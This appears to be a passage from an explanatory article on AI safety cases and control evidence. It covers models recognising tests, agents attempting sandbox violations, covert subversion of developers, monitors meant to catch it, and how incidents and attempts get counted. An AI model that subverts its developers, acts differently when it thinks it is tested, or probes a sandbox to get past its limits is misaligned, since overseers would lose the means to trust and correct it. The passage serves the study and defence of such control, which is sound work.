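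An agent's behaviour matters more as its access widens, for example when it has to send email. But test results about behaviour are harder to apply to real use because models may recognise a test. In one study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the evaluation itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

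If the prototype attempted a violation in 1.7% of runs and its limits failed against 1% of attempts, about 17 of 100,000 runs would end in a successful violation, assuming the limits were equally likely to fail against every attempt. But a persistent agent makes more attempts and has longer to find a flaw, so the true figure could be much higher.

Outside assessors are now examining claims of this kind at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. One is that, during internal use, models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions. The others are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

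The first of these concerns a clean log and depends heavily on the other three. For example, finding no subversion during internal use would mean little if the reasoning behind it were undetectable. Apollo plans to publish its limitations and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi, a blogger who covers AI, welcomes the project but argues it falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

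### Where the log fits in a safety case

A safety case brings such claims together. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to the most advanced AI systems and argued that developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

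"Safe enough" means that the risk is acceptable, so someone has to decide how much risk that is. An upper bound of 1.7% is just a number until the team compares it with the rate of attempts it could tolerate. A short safety case for the prototype might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaves the sandbox except the patch | Connection tests before each run | A new service, or a newly discovered flaw in the sandbox |
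| The patch is safe to use | Human review, and the original tests run elsewhere | Reviewers who miss planted flaws |
| The prototype rarely tries to overstep | The 300 clean runs, with the measured sensitivity | A new model, or different tasks |
| The team would notice a violation and stop the run | Planted violations that trigger the alarm | Activity outside the log |

The clean log is the main evidence for only one of the four claims. The table also shows when the team has to reconsider its case. For example, if the team switches to a new model, the 300 runs no longer support the third claim, though the connection tests may still support the first.

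OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds complexity.

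The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several guidelines that would make a log without violations better evidence of safety. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, having models attack the sandbox and every service an agent could use during training, and running live monitors with high recall, meaning they miss few violations. It also wants developers to track how often models recognise a test, and to set thresholds for blocking a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a case built on them wouldn't show that a model is safe for staff or customers to use.

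Critics doubt the method as well as the details. Feakins and colleagues, drawing on the older field of safety assurance, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers OpenAI's list a large improvement on current practice but worries that it relies on listing risks, presumably because a list includes only risks someone has thought of. He doesn't think the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

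thezvi also argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. The US agencies draw the line differently. They define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, and ask companies to report near-misses voluntarily as well. Under a definition like theirs, a company could truthfully report no incidents while its agents tried the same locked door every day. A safety case should therefore give the number of attempts as well.
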